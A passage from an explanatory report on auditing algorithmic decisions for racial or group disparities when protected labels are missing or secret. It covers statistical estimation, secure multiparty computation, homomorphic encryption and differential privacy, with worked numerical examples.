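How large the error can be is clear from McCartan and colleagues' test on North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats exceeds that of white voters by 54.6 points, but the most popular BISG estimate put the difference at 24.1. Their own method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5. It relies on comparisons between surnames. Suppose that in one district equally many applicants have each of two surnames. Group B makes up 20% of the people with the first surname and 80% of those with the second, and the lender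 approves 56% and 44% of them. If surnames make no difference to approval within a group, the two equations

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.56 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.44

give approval rates of a = 60% for group A and b = 40% for group B, a gap of 20 points. Weighting would have put it at 7.2. The condition fails if whoever makes the decision reacts to the names themselves, so the method suits an automated credit score better than a recruiter reading CVs.

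### Counting a group without identifying its members

A disparity in lending depends on how many people in each group got a loan. An auditor can estimate these numbers without knowing which group each person belongs to, a task statisticians call quantification. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applies quantification to audits.

One standard method, adjusted counting, starts with a mediocre classifier. Suppose it assigns 80% of the people in group B to group B, but also 30% of those in group A. Among the lender's 440 approved applicants, it puts 202 in group B. Although 90 of these labels are wrong, the auditor can recover the true number, x, by solving 0.8x + 0.3(440 − x) = 202, which gives x = 140. Among the 560 rejected applicants, the classifier puts 298 in group B, and the same correction gives 260. Group B's approval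 rate is therefore 140/400, or 35%, compared with 300/600, or 50%, for group A. Without the correction, the auditor would have found a gap of 7.2 points instead of 15.

Fabris and colleagues show that both estimates described by Chen and colleagues are special cases of quantification. They also show that other quantification methods did better in experiments covering five practical difficulties, such as applicants who differ from the people used for training. Two of the methods estimated disparities accurately while classifying individuals poorly. This helps protect privacy, because a company can use such a method to measure its disparity without gaining a reliable way to sort its customers by race.

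To estimate the classifier's error rates, Fabris and colleagues assume an additional set of people whose group labels are known. They run the model under audit on these people and train separate estimators for those it approves and those it rejects. A voluntary survey could provide this set, and LinkedIn has combined survey answers with BISG in its own audits. The volunteers can have a different mix of groups from the applicants, but the classifier's error rates within each group must be similar for both. Self-selection can violate this condition, for instance if the people in group B who volunteer are unusually easy to recognise.

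### What separate datasets can establish

All these estimates fill a gap in the data with an assumption. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021) ask what an auditor can conclude without such an assumption. They consider two datasets that nobody can link person by person. One, such as the lender's files, contains decisions and proxies, and the other, such as a census, contains proxies and group labels.

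Suppose the auditor divides the same 1,000 applicants into two new areas that are more segregated than north and south, and knows how many people in each area belong to group B.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| In group B | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Approved | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| Fewest possible approvals in group B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Most possible approvals in group B | 120 | 40 | 160 |

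Area 1 has only 40 applicants from group A, so at least 80 of its 120 approvals went to group B. In area 2, anywhere from none to all of the 40 people in group B may have got a loan. In general, if a share p of an area's applicants is approved and a share q belongs to group B, the share who are both approved and in group B lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

Group B's approval rate is therefore between 20% and 40%. The remaining approvals went to group A, so its rate is between 46.7% and 60%. Group A's rate is lowest when group B's is highest, so the gap is between 6.7 and 40 points. The auditor can be certain that group B is at a disadvantage, but can't tell exactly how large the disadvantage is. The likeliest-label method would report a gap of 23.3 points and the weighted method 19.4, but the true gap of 15 points fits the data equally well.

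The old division into north and south is much less informative. Group B could have received anything from 0 to 230 approvals, so the gap could be anywhere from 73.3 points in group A's favour to 22.5 points in group B's. Narrowing either range would require better proxies or further assumptions rather than more applicants with the same proportions.

Real proxies often predict group membership only weakly. Kallus and colleagues calculated bounds on the disparity in 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. The bounds all contained the true disparity, but they were wide and none ruled out zero. The method gave more informative bounds for a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because some of the genes that affect the dose are also strongly associated with ancestry. Using these genes as proxies, they established that the model was less likely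 to correctly recommend a high dose to Asian patients than to others.

The bounds can be wrong if the two datasets describe different populations. A census counts an area's residents, but the bounds in the lending example depend on the number of applicants from each group. If people in group B apply less often than their neighbours, the 360 is wrong and the true gap may lie outside the range. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) address mismatched data in *Beyond Internal Data*. Their example is a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations and takes the link between occupation and ethnicity from a census. They generate many complete populations that fit the available data and compute the disparity in each. In 25,000 simulated cases, most with deliberately distorted data, the resulting range always contained the true value.

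They also suggest using the average over all these populations as an estimate. Its mean error was close to zero, but individual errors had a spread of about 15 percentage points, as large as the lender's disparity itself, so the range is more trustworthy. The simulations used only two binary inputs and one binary protected attribute, and computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

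An auditor can apply the same reasoning to people who do not answer a survey. In the earlier example of skewed replies, 300 people in group A and 135 in group B responded, and the disparity seemed to vanish. The lender knows that 220 of the 565 people who did not reply got a loan. Even if the third party also knew that group B had 400 applicants in total, the gap could be anything from 44 points in group A's favour to 48 points in group B's. To narrow that range, the third party would need proxies for the groups of those who did not reply, or a good reason to believe that they resemble those who did.

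## How can a disparity be computed on data that stays secret?

When applicants are willing to give their group labels, nobody has to store the labels in readable form. Secure multiparty computation lets the lender and a third party count the people in group B who got a loan without either being able to read any label. The idea dates from 1982, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) lists a Danish sugar-beet auction in 2008 and tax-fraud detection in Estonia in 2015 among the technique's practical uses.

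### Splitting a label into shares

Secret sharing works with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 101, for example, counting starts again at 0 after 100, so 101 becomes 0 and 102 becomes 1. An applicant in group B has the label 1, and everyone else has the label 0. To share a label of 1, the applicant's browser picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 65, and sends it to the third party. It sends the lender 1 − 65 = −64, which is 37 modulo 101. The two shares, 37 and 65, add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101.

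The lender can't learn anything about the label from the 37. If the label were 0, the third party's share would be 64 instead of 65, and the browser was equally likely to pick either. The wrap-around is essential because if the browser just added the label to a random number from 0 to 100, a total of 101 would reveal that the label was 1.

Here are the shares for four applicants:

| Applicant | Decision | Label | Lender's share | Third party's share |
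|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| 2 | approved | 0 | 88 | 13 |
| 3 | rejected | 1 | 5 | 97 |
| 4 | approved | 1 | 71 | 31 |
| Sum of all four | | 3 | 100 | 4 |
| Sum of approved only | | 2 | 95 | 8 |

Each party adds up its own column without contacting the other, and then they exchange only their sums. The first pair of sums gives 100 + 4 = 104, which is 3 modulo 101, so three applicants belong to group B. The second gives 95 + 8 = 103, which is 2 modulo 101, so two of those three got a loan. With the full 1,000 applicants, the 140 approvals in group B would wrap around and appear as 39, so real systems use a much larger modulus, often 2⁶⁴.

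Employers in Boston have used a sum of this kind for about a decade to measure pay gaps. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*, each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals for men, women and racial groups. It sends the disguised totals to a university server and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers from all companies and sends the server only their sum. The server can then work out the combined pay totals but not those of any one company. Massachusetts has since adopted the system statewide. Encryption does not prevent missing answers, however. In Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*, the project's lead cryptographer estimated that 30 to 40% of companies took part in the first statewide round.

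### Multiplying two secrets

To add up the approved rows, the third party had to know which applicants got a loan. If the lender wants to keep that secret too, it can write each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0 and split these numbers the same way. The number of approvals in group B is then the sum of label × decision over all applicants. But each party now has to help multiply two numbers it does not know.

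The standard solution uses a prepared triple, which Lee and Arastehfard, in *Beaver's Triples Explained*, trace to a 1991 paper by Beaver. A triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. Here a = 20, b = 30 and c = 95, because 600 leaves a remainder of 95 when divided by 101. The parties hold shares of all three numbers but know none of them. For applicant 1, they start with these values:

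| | Value | Lender's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label x | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Decision y | 1 | 50 | 52 |
| a | 20 | 60 | 61 |
| b | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| c | 95 | 40 | 55 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of the label. The lender gets 37 − 60 = −23, or 78, and the third party gets 65 − 61 = 4. They tell each other these results and add them, which gives 82.
2. They do the same with the decision and b. The lender gets 50 − 12 = 38, the third party gets 52 − 18 = 34, and the sum is 72.
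3. The lender computes 72 × 60 + 82 × 12 + 40 = 5,344, which is 92 modulo 101.
4. The third party computes 72 × 61 + 82 × 18 + 55 and adds 82 × 72. The total is 11,827, which is 10 modulo 101.

The parties now hold 92 and 10 as shares of the product. These add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101. This is correct because applicant 1 belongs to group B and got a loan.

The method works because the 82 is x − a and the 72 is y − b. Therefore

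xy = (82 + a)(72 + b) = 82 × 72 + 72a + 82b + c

Both parties know 82 and 72, so each can multiply its shares of a and b by these numbers on its own. The 82 does not reveal the label, because a label of 0 and an a of 19 would have given the same number. But the parties must never use a triple twice, because two equal labels masked by the same a would give the same result.

In a real audit, each party adds up its shares of all the products, and the parties exchange only these totals, so they do not reveal the product for any one applicant. An audit of 1,000 applicants takes 1,000 triples, but the parties can prepare these in advance because triples do not depend on anyone's data. They can also send all the masked numbers at once. In *An Introduction to Multi-Party Computation*, Keller (2025) shows that software can group independent multiplications in this way, so the parties need not wait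 for a reply after each one.

### From counts to a rate

At the end of the lender's audit, the parties hold shares of four counts: 300 approvals among 600 applicants in group A, and 140 among 400 in group B. The simplest option is to reveal the counts and divide approvals by applicants in each group.

If the counts should stay secret, the parties can still test whether the lender meets the four-fifths rule. They need no division for this, because

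140/400 ≥ 0.8 × 300/600

is the same condition as

5 × 140 × 600 ≥ 4 × 300 × 400

The left side is 420,000 and the right side is 480,000, so the lender fails. The multiplications work as above. The comparison is harder because a share doesn't reveal how large the secret number is. The parties therefore convert the numbers into secret bits and compare those. They may use a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts a logic circuit and the other evaluates it but cannot read the values inside. At the end, they reveal only whether the lender passed.

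A similar test handles more than two groups. He and colleagues assign a code number to each group and −1 to people who decline to answer. The employer receives a share for everybody, so it cannot tell who declined. A secret equality test then turns each code into shares of 1 if the person belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise. Multiplying two such results allows a count of people in both groups, such as women over 37.

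Computing the rate without revealing the counts requires dividing numbers that stay secret, which is slow and approximate. The parties must represent fractions as whole numbers. With 16 binary digits after the point, for example, they store 0.35 as 22,938, because 22,938/65,536 is about 0.35001. In tests on synthetic job applications, He and colleagues found that calculations on secret data differed from ordinary ones by about one part in a billion, far too little to affect an audit.

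### Adding encrypted numbers and matching two lists

Suppose a research centre already has readable labels from a survey. Splitting them would now achieve little, but the lender can instead encrypt each of its decisions with additive homomorphic encryption, which allows someone to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The centre adds the encrypted decisions of everyone in group B without seeing any individual decision, and the lender decrypts the total, 140, without seeing anyone's label.

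A common version is the Paillier scheme. With a toy public key of 15, the encryption of a number m is

(1 + 15m) × r¹⁵ modulo 225

where r is a random number. With r = 2, the lender's encryption of an approval is 38, and with r = 7 it is 88. The research centre can't tell that both stand for 1. To add them, it multiplies them and gets 3,344, or 194 modulo 225. The lender decrypts this by raising it to the fourth power, which gives 121 modulo 225. It subtracts 1, divides by 15 to get 8 and multiplies by 4. The result is 32, or 2 modulo 15, as it should be. The steps of the decryption depend on the factors of the public key, 3 and 5, which are obvious here but infeasible to find for a key of 2,048 bits. Before the centre returns the total, it adds a fresh encryption of 0 so that the lender cannot work out which decisions went into it.

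This scheme can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, but it can't multiply two encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption can, though in 2022 Escudero judged it too slow for many purposes.

The lender and the research centre also have to match their records. If they have no common reference numbers, they might use email addresses, but the lender does not want to disclose its customers, nor the centre its survey respondents. Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the others. Replacing each address with a scrambled code is not enough if both use the same public method, because either could scramble a list of likely addresses and look for matches.

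One method uses encryption in which the order of the keys does not matter. Suppose an address corresponds to the number 2, the lender's secret key is 3 and the centre's is 7. The lender sends 2³ = 8, and the centre raises this to the seventh power, which gives 89 modulo 101. The centre sends 2⁷ = 128, which is 27 modulo 101, and the lender raises this to the third power, which also gives 89. The doubly encrypted entries match, though neither party has shown the other the address.

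*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) combines both tools in a protocol for use between teams at LinkedIn. One team shuffles the doubly encrypted entries before the other matches them, so that nobody can trace the matched rows back to people. The protocol uses probabilities instead of labels. If an applicant has a 62.5% chance of belonging to group B, the team that holds the probabilities multiplies the encrypted decision by 0.625, scaled to a whole number, and adds the product to the total. This gives the weighted estimate of Chen and colleagues, with the same bias when neighbours get unequal treatment.

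### Blind Justice

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, built an early system that used multiparty computation to enforce fairness. Each applicant splits their sensitive attributes between the lender and a regulator, who can then work together to train a fair model, check whether an existing model is fair, and verify that a decision came from the model that was checked.

The first is to certify a model. The regulator enters the applicants' other data, the lender enters its model, and the joint computation checks whether the model meets a fairness condition. It also produces a hash of the model, a short string that would almost certainly change if the lender altered the model at all. The regulator keeps the hash but cannot reconstruct the model from it.

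They can also train a fair model together. In this case the lender holds the non-sensitive data, and only the lender receives the finished model.

Finally, they can verify that the lender uses the certified model. When a rejected applicant challenges the decision, the lender has to enter its model again. If the fingerprint matches, the computation shows what the certified model would have decided. If that differs from the decision the applicant received, the lender used a different model. This check only detects a switch if someone affected by it makes a challenge.

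The fairness condition is based on the ratio of approval rates, which for the lender in the example is 0.70. Training cannot easily use this ratio because it jumps whenever a decision changes. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore limit the covariance between group membership and the model's score:

|(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θ·xᵢ| ≤ c

Here zᵢ is applicant i's label, z̄ is the average label, xᵢ is the applicant's other data and θ is the list of the model's weights. A smaller c makes the condition stricter.

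The team used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Even this model required shortcuts. Multiplying two floating-point numbers in secret took more than 15 milliseconds at the time, so one pass through the largest dataset, which had 65,536 records with 23 inputs each, would have taken over six hours. The team switched to whole numbers that stand for fractions and replaced the model's S-shaped curve with straight lines. They also cut the number of records in each dataset to a power of two, because dividing by a power of two takes little computation.

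They ran the system on a laptop, with these results:

| Dataset | Records used for training | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 512 | 0.25 s | 1 min |
| COMPAS criminal-risk scores | 4,096 | 0.29 s | 7 min |
| Adult (income) | 16,384 | 0.80 s | 43 min |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 0.83 s | 51 min |
| Police stops | 65,536 | 0.77 s | 111 min |

These times leave out the preparation of triples. Training was at least thousands of times slower than without encryption, but a lender might train a model only a few times a year. Across these datasets and a synthetic one, accuracy stayed within 4% of that of a standard unencrypted method. Results were weakest on COMPAS, where the team imposed the condition on seven sensitive attributes at once, one of which had only ten positive cases. As the condition became stricter, the model tended to predict a negative outcome for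 everyone.

The experiments also revealed a weakness in the fairness condition. One training method satisfied it by shrinking all the model's weights, which left the gap in decisions mostly unchanged. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, and two applicants have scores of 2 and −1. If it divides all its weights by 1,000, the scores become 0.002 and −0.001. The decisions are the same, but the covariance is 1,000 times smaller. Kilbertus and colleagues rejected this method for training, but their certification step checks the same condition, so a lender could presumably get an unfair model certified by shrinking its weights. Counting actual approvals would prevent this, but it would require a secret comparison for every applicant.

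### PrivFair

In *Blind Justice*, one of the two parties sees the applicants' non-sensitive data. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) hides both the model and the entire audit set. It also handles more kinds of models and fairness measures, but it only audits models and does not train them.

The model provider and the auditor can run the computation between themselves or hand it to three servers. In the three-server version, they split every number into three shares and give each server two of them. A label of 1 might become 37, 50 and 15, which add up to 102, or 1 modulo 101. One server gets 37 and 50, another 50 and 15, and the last 15 and 37. Two shares reveal nothing about the label without the third, but any two servers have all three shares between them and could reconstruct it.

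The servers run the secret model on the secret audit set to obtain secret decisions. They compare these with the true outcomes and labels, count the correct and incorrect decisions in each group, and use secret division to turn the counts into rates. They send their shares of the rates to the auditor, who adds the shares to recover the rates. The servers do not learn how many people belong to each group.

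Pentyala and colleagues tested a credit-scoring model with 47 parameters on 200 applicants, and an emotion-recognition neural network with 1.48 million parameters on 56 images of faces. The times below are for computing demographic parity in the credit model and comparing error rates in the image model. Unlike the times for *Blind Justice*, they include all the preparation.

| Model and set-up | Protection against curious parties | Protection against cheating parties |
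|---|---|---|
| Credit, three servers | 1.4 s | 6.4 s |
| Credit, two parties | 3.3 s | 239 s |
| Images, three servers | 30 s | 199 s |
| Images, two parties | 98 min | 11.9 hours |

The three-server version is much faster because it assumes that at most one server is dishonest, whereas in the two-party version each side trusts only itself.

Running the neural network took nearly all of the 11.9 hours, almost 13 minutes per image. Computing the fairness measure afterwards took less than four minutes. This suggests a faster audit, in which the lender enters the decisions it has already made and the parties only count them. But the lender could then enter false decisions, whereas PrivFair computes the decisions from whatever model the lender enters.

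### What has become faster

These timings are now four to eight years old. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) noted that secure computation had become much faster and that its commercial use was growing. In their 2026 trial with InfoJobs, He and colleagues processed 1,778,532 past applications in about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines.

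That is over 600 applications a second, but the gain over PrivFair does not show an equal improvement in the cryptography, because He and colleagues counted past decisions and did not have to run a model in secret. InfoJobs also acted as the third party itself, so the test did not involve two organisations exchanging data over the internet. The test does show that an audit of this kind is fast enough to run every day on a large platform. Running a neural network in secret still takes far more computation, and language models are much larger than the network in PrivFair.

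### What the parties still have to trust

The most important assumption is that the organisations holding the shares do not collude. If they combined the two parts of a label, nothing in the computation would show it.

This assumption matters more in a fairness audit than in many other multiparty computations. When two companies compute on their own secrets, each has a reason to guard its share. In an audit, the labels belong to the applicants, who take no part in the computation and must rely on others to keep the shares apart. Applicants could in principle do the computing themselves, but Kilbertus et al. rejected this because it would be much slower and everyone would have to be online at the same time. They chose a regulator as the second party, arguing that it has no incentive to help the lender. He et al. suggest a research centre or a non-profit organisation. In their trial, though,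 InfoJobs held both sets of shares, so the split did not protect anyone from InfoJobs.

Even without colluding, a party can falsify the result. If the lender adds 5 to its sum for the four applicants above, the number of approvals in group B becomes 7 instead of 2. Both *Blind Justice* and the InfoJobs protocol assume that the parties follow the rules. Keller points out that servers can check one another if more than one of them holds each share, as in PrivFair's three-server version. In the credit audit, protection against cheating made that version about five times slower and the two-party version about 70 times slower.

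No protocol can verify that the original data are true. Secrecy makes errors harder to spot, because nobody can look through the labels for odd entries. If a faulty form gave one applicant a label of 50, a plain sum would count that person as 50 people. The parties can catch this error by computing x(1 − x) for each label x, since the result is 0 only if the label is 0 or 1. They cannot catch an applicant who gives the wrong group, or a lender that reports a rejection as an approval. Kilbertus and colleagues could have hidden the applicants' other data too, with about twice the computation, but the regulator could not then have checked those data.

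The parties also have to agree in advance on what to compute. An auditor with readable data can notice that the south has a low approval rate and look into it. An auditor who holds only shares needs the other party's consent and another run for each new question. To measure equal opportunity in hiring, the parties have to decide who counts as qualified. He and colleagues expect large platforms to rely on an algorithm's matching scores for this, but those scores may themselves be biased. Each answer also discloses something about the people in the data, and Baccarini and colleagues point out that the usual security guarantees do not cover this risk.

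## What can the audit's result reveal about individuals?

As the earlier example of two audits a day apart showed, exact counts can disclose a label even if the computation keeps it secret. This is called a differencing attack, and it can be done with only the gap in approval rates. Suppose the gap is 15.00 points on Monday and the lender approves one new applicant on Tuesday. The applicant is in group A if the gap rises to 15.08 points and in group B if it falls to 14.84.

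### Learning labels by changing the model

The lender can change the model instead of waiting for new applicants. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) consider a bank where only the compliance team sees the group labels, and that team tells the developers each model's disparity. The developers know everything about the people in the test except their group labels.

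The developers can find out a rejected applicant's group by submitting their model and then a second version that differs only in approving this applicant. The applicant is in group A if the gap rises by 1/600 (0.17 percentage points), and in group B if it falls by 1/400 (0.25 percentage points). The two versions are almost equally accurate, so the request looks like ordinary fine-tuning.

The developers can also recover everyone's label. Each reported gap gives them an equation with the labels as unknowns, so 1,000 sufficiently different models are enough to solve for 1,000 people, and far fewer are enough if one group is small. Hamman and colleagues tested this on census income data in which about a tenth of the people were Black and the rest white. They trained one model and made variants by adding a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each person's score. They recovered the race of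 all 100 people in the test from the gaps of 40 variants, and 400 variants were enough for 1,000 people. The 40 variants had an average accuracy of 86%, so any of them could have passed for a real candidate model.

Reporting the gap without its sign does little to protect individuals, because the developers can still sort people into two groups and can usually tell which is which from the groups' sizes or a single known label. The compliance team could test the models on people the developers know nothing about, but those people may not resemble the lender's applicants.

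### Minimum sizes, query limits and verdicts

Many databases block questions about groups smaller than a set size, such as five people. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) show in *Anonymization* how to get around this. Someone asks how many people in a city own property, then asks again, excluding men with a certain birth date and postcode. Both questions cover thousands of people, but if only one man fits the description, the difference shows whether he owns property. They cite a study that found 9 of 35 American state health-data websites vulnerable to such attacks.

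A minimum group size would not have prevented the lender's discovery on Tuesday, because group B has 400 members. If the auditor instead waited for at least six new applicants before publishing again, someone could submit five fake applications with known labels alongside the real one. *Inference Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a similar weakness in a planned Icelandic medical database. Anyone able to enter a record for a patient could have watched it appear on the research system seconds later and so learned the patient's code.

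Withholding a small group's figures may not hide them. If a lender's applicants fall into two large groups and a third group of four people, and the auditor publishes counts only for the large groups, the lender can subtract those counts from its own totals to get the third group's figures. To prevent this, the auditor has to withhold another group's figures as well, which makes the audit less useful.

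A cap on the number of queries limits how much the answers reveal, but one or two exact answers are enough to expose a person. The auditor could also refuse any question whose answer would be revealing when combined with earlier answers. Anderson points out that this check gets harder as answers accumulate, and that users can collude or register twice. Gadotti and colleagues note that a refusal can itself leak information, for instance if the auditor refuses only when the true answer would expose someone.

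Even a pass-or-fail verdict, which contains less information than a number, can reveal a person's group. Suppose a version of the lender's model approves 300 people in group A and 159 in group B, one fewer than the four-fifths rule requires in group B. If the lender approves one more applicant, the verdict changes to a pass if that person is in group B and remains a fail if they are in group A. The lender can repeat this with each rejected applicant. It can find such a version without knowing the counts, by starting with a model that fails and one that approves everyone, then repeatedly testing a version halfway between the latest failing and passing ones. About ten tests will lead to two versions that differ by one person and get different verdicts.

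Each verdict is only one yes-or-no answer, so exposing everybody would take about one test per person. A strict cap on the number of tests therefore protects individuals better when the audit reports verdicts than when it reports exact gaps. The drawback is that a lender with a ratio of 0.79 gets the same verdict as one with a ratio of 0.30.

### Differential privacy

These rules block particular questions. Differential privacy instead limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the published results, whatever else they know. The auditor adds random noise in such a way that changing one person's label makes little difference to the probability of any result. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ in one label, M the noisy audit and S any set of possible results. The audit is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

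P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one label as with the other. A lender that initially put an applicant's chance of being in group B at 50% can become at most 73% sure from the result. For a southern applicant, whose chance is 62.5% based on location alone, the limit is 82%.

At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the inequality guarantees almost nothing. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) says that typical values run from 0.01 to about 1.1, but that values up to 10 are used in practice and Apple has reported using 4 and 8. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) fairly criticizes companies for advertising differential privacy as one guarantee regardless of the ε they choose.

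The privacy loss from repeated answers adds up, so two reports at ε = 1 give a combined guarantee of ε = 2. If the lender wants to test ten versions of its model with a total of ε = 1, each answer gets ε = 0.1 and needs ten times as much noise as a single answer at ε = 1. A fixed total works like a query cap, except that the lender can choose between a few precise answers and many noisy ones.

### Noise on the final figure

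In the central form of differential privacy, someone computes the exact result and adds noise before publishing it. How much noise is necessary depends on how far one label can move the result. In a group of n people, one label moves the approval rate by about 1/n. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and gives it a standard deviation of √2/(nε):

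| Group size | Effect of one label | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 points | 0.35 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 1.4 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 5 points | 7 points | 71 points |

At ε = 1, the noise for group B, which has 400 members, is very small compared with a 15-point gap. For a group of 20, the noise alone moves the rate by more than 15 points in about 5% of audits.

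The calculation covers a single rate, published once, and assumes the group's size is fixed and public. But a person whose label changes leaves one group and joins the other, which affects both rates. Publishing both rates with this much noise can therefore use as much as twice the privacy budget.

The assumption that the group's size is public matters even more. If the size is secret, an auditor who adds less noise for larger groups reveals something about the labels through the amount of noise. The cautious solution is to add enough noise for the worst case, which Hamman and colleagues take to be a group of two, where one label can move the gap by about 50 points. At ε = 1, the noise would then exceed 35 points half the time, which would make the lender's audit worthless.

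Hamman and colleagues propose a compromise based on smooth sensitivity. The auditor considers how many labels, k, would have to change before the group became dangerously small, and gives less weight to unlikely cases that are further from the real data. For one query, the smooth sensitivity is the largest value, over all k from 0 to N_B − 2, of

e^(−εk/6) × [1/(N_A + k + 1) + 1/(N_B − k)]

where N_A and N_B are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups. For the lender, 398 labels would have to change before group B had only two members, so the real data determine the result: 1/601 + 1/400, or 0.42 points. The auditor multiplies this by 6/ε and by a random number from a Cauchy distribution. At ε = 1, half of the answers are within 2.5 points of the truth. However, the Cauchy distribution produces extreme values unusually often, and about one answer in ten is off by more than 15 points. A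 variant with Laplace noise has fewer extreme errors but allows a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails.

In the experiment with 40 models and 100 people, Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 7.8 points at ε = 5, compared with 66 for the worst-case method. At ε = 10, the errors were 1.2 and 23.7 points. With either method, the attack did little better than guessing. The error figures need caution because, with 40 answers and about ten people in the smaller group, the noise from the published formula at ε = 5 would nearly always exceed 100 points, the largest gap possible. The formula does clearly show the advantage for a single query on a large group.

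### Noise on each label

The central form needs the least noise, but NIST, the American standards agency, points out that it requires somebody trustworthy to hold the exact data. The local form adds noise to each person's data before anyone else sees them, usually through randomised response. With two groups and ε = 1, each applicant's browser reports the true label with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and the wrong one otherwise. Nobody who sees the report can be sure it is true.

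The auditor corrects for the false labels in the same way as for a classifier's mistakes. Of the lender's 440 approved applicants, 140 are in group B, but on average 183 will report being in it. If x is the number actually in group B, solving 0.731x + 0.269(440 − x) = 183 gives x = 140. In any one audit, though, this estimate has a standard deviation of 20 people, which for a group of 20 is as large as the group itself. If the auditor instead adds Laplace noise to the exact count, the standard deviation is 1.4. Even if group B's size is known, its approval rate is uncertain by 5 percentage points with false labels, compared with 0.35 with Laplace noise.

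Local noise therefore suits companies with enormous numbers of users. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) presents a method for measuring whether a model that runs on people's phones works worse for some groups. Each phone randomises both the owner's group and the model's performance, since performance may reveal something about the group. Juarez and Korolova calculate that the method needs about 10 million phones at ε = 1.86 to keep the error below one point with 99% probability. With 100,000 phones, the same ε guarantees only an error below 10 points. Their simulation confirmed that these limits are pessimistic, but a lender with 1,000 applicants still has far too few people to use the method.

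Osoba and colleagues chose local differential privacy, which adds noise to each answer, for the survey data in LinkedIn's audits because encryption does not prevent anyone from comparing the results of repeated runs. They argue that this method protects people better than Meta's system for checking ad delivery, which adds noise only to the totals. Besides adding noise, LinkedIn sets minimum population sizes and bans certain measurements.

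Multiparty computation can avoid both the trusted holder and most of the extra error. The lender and the third party each add noise to their share of the total before revealing it. Each can subtract its own noise from the published result, but not the other's. If each party's noise is enough by itself to protect the labels, the standard deviation for group B's rate at ε = 1 is 0.5 points, only slightly more than with a trusted holder.

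### Releasing noisy records once

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that a platform send the auditor one noisy dataset instead of answering questions. The auditor specifies the protected attribute and the number of records. The platform runs its model on its own data and either randomises every column or generates artificial records with similar statistics. Calculations on differentially private data do not weaken the privacy guarantee, so the auditor can investigate new questions without another run of the model or the platform's consent.

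In tests on two income datasets, the auditor's estimates came close to the true disparity at ε = 10, even with modest samples, but were less accurate at small values of ε. The rival auditor used for comparison was easy to beat, because it knew nothing about the platform's users and made up test cases by choosing each characteristic at random. The design also assumes that the platform already has the group labels and releases honest data, so it would not help a credit-card company that lacks labels or expose one that falsifies its data.

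### Small groups

Small groups are hard to measure even without privacy noise. If the auditor treats 20 applicants as a sample of those the lender might get, an approval rate of 35% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points from chance alone. Halving the group raises this sampling error by about 40% but doubles the error from privacy noise, so the noise makes up a larger share of the error as groups shrink. Juarez and Korolova found that, with local noise, errors grew rapidly for groups that made up less than 1% of users.

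A presentation on NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists this as a hazard and warns that differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias. An audit may give a precise figure for the majority and an almost meaningless one for a minority that has more reason to worry about discrimination. The problem is worse for groups defined by several attributes, such as older women in a small ethnic group. Setting a minimum group size does not solve this, because it leaves these people out of the results.

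The auditor can reduce the noise by pooling several years of decisions. With 20 applicants a year, pooling five years gives a group of 100 and cuts the noise at ε = 1 from 7 percentage points to 1.4, provided that the auditor publishes only the pooled figure. The drawback is delay, since the lender may have been rejecting people unfairly for five years before the result is published.

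## What happened when companies ran such audits on real systems?

LinkedIn now uses encrypted audits to check its ranking systems for racial disparities. The Spanish job platform InfoJobs has tested a similar design on past applications. Employers around Boston have measured pay gaps with multiparty computation for about a decade. Under a legal settlement, Meta has measured who sees its housing ads.

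### LinkedIn's two teams

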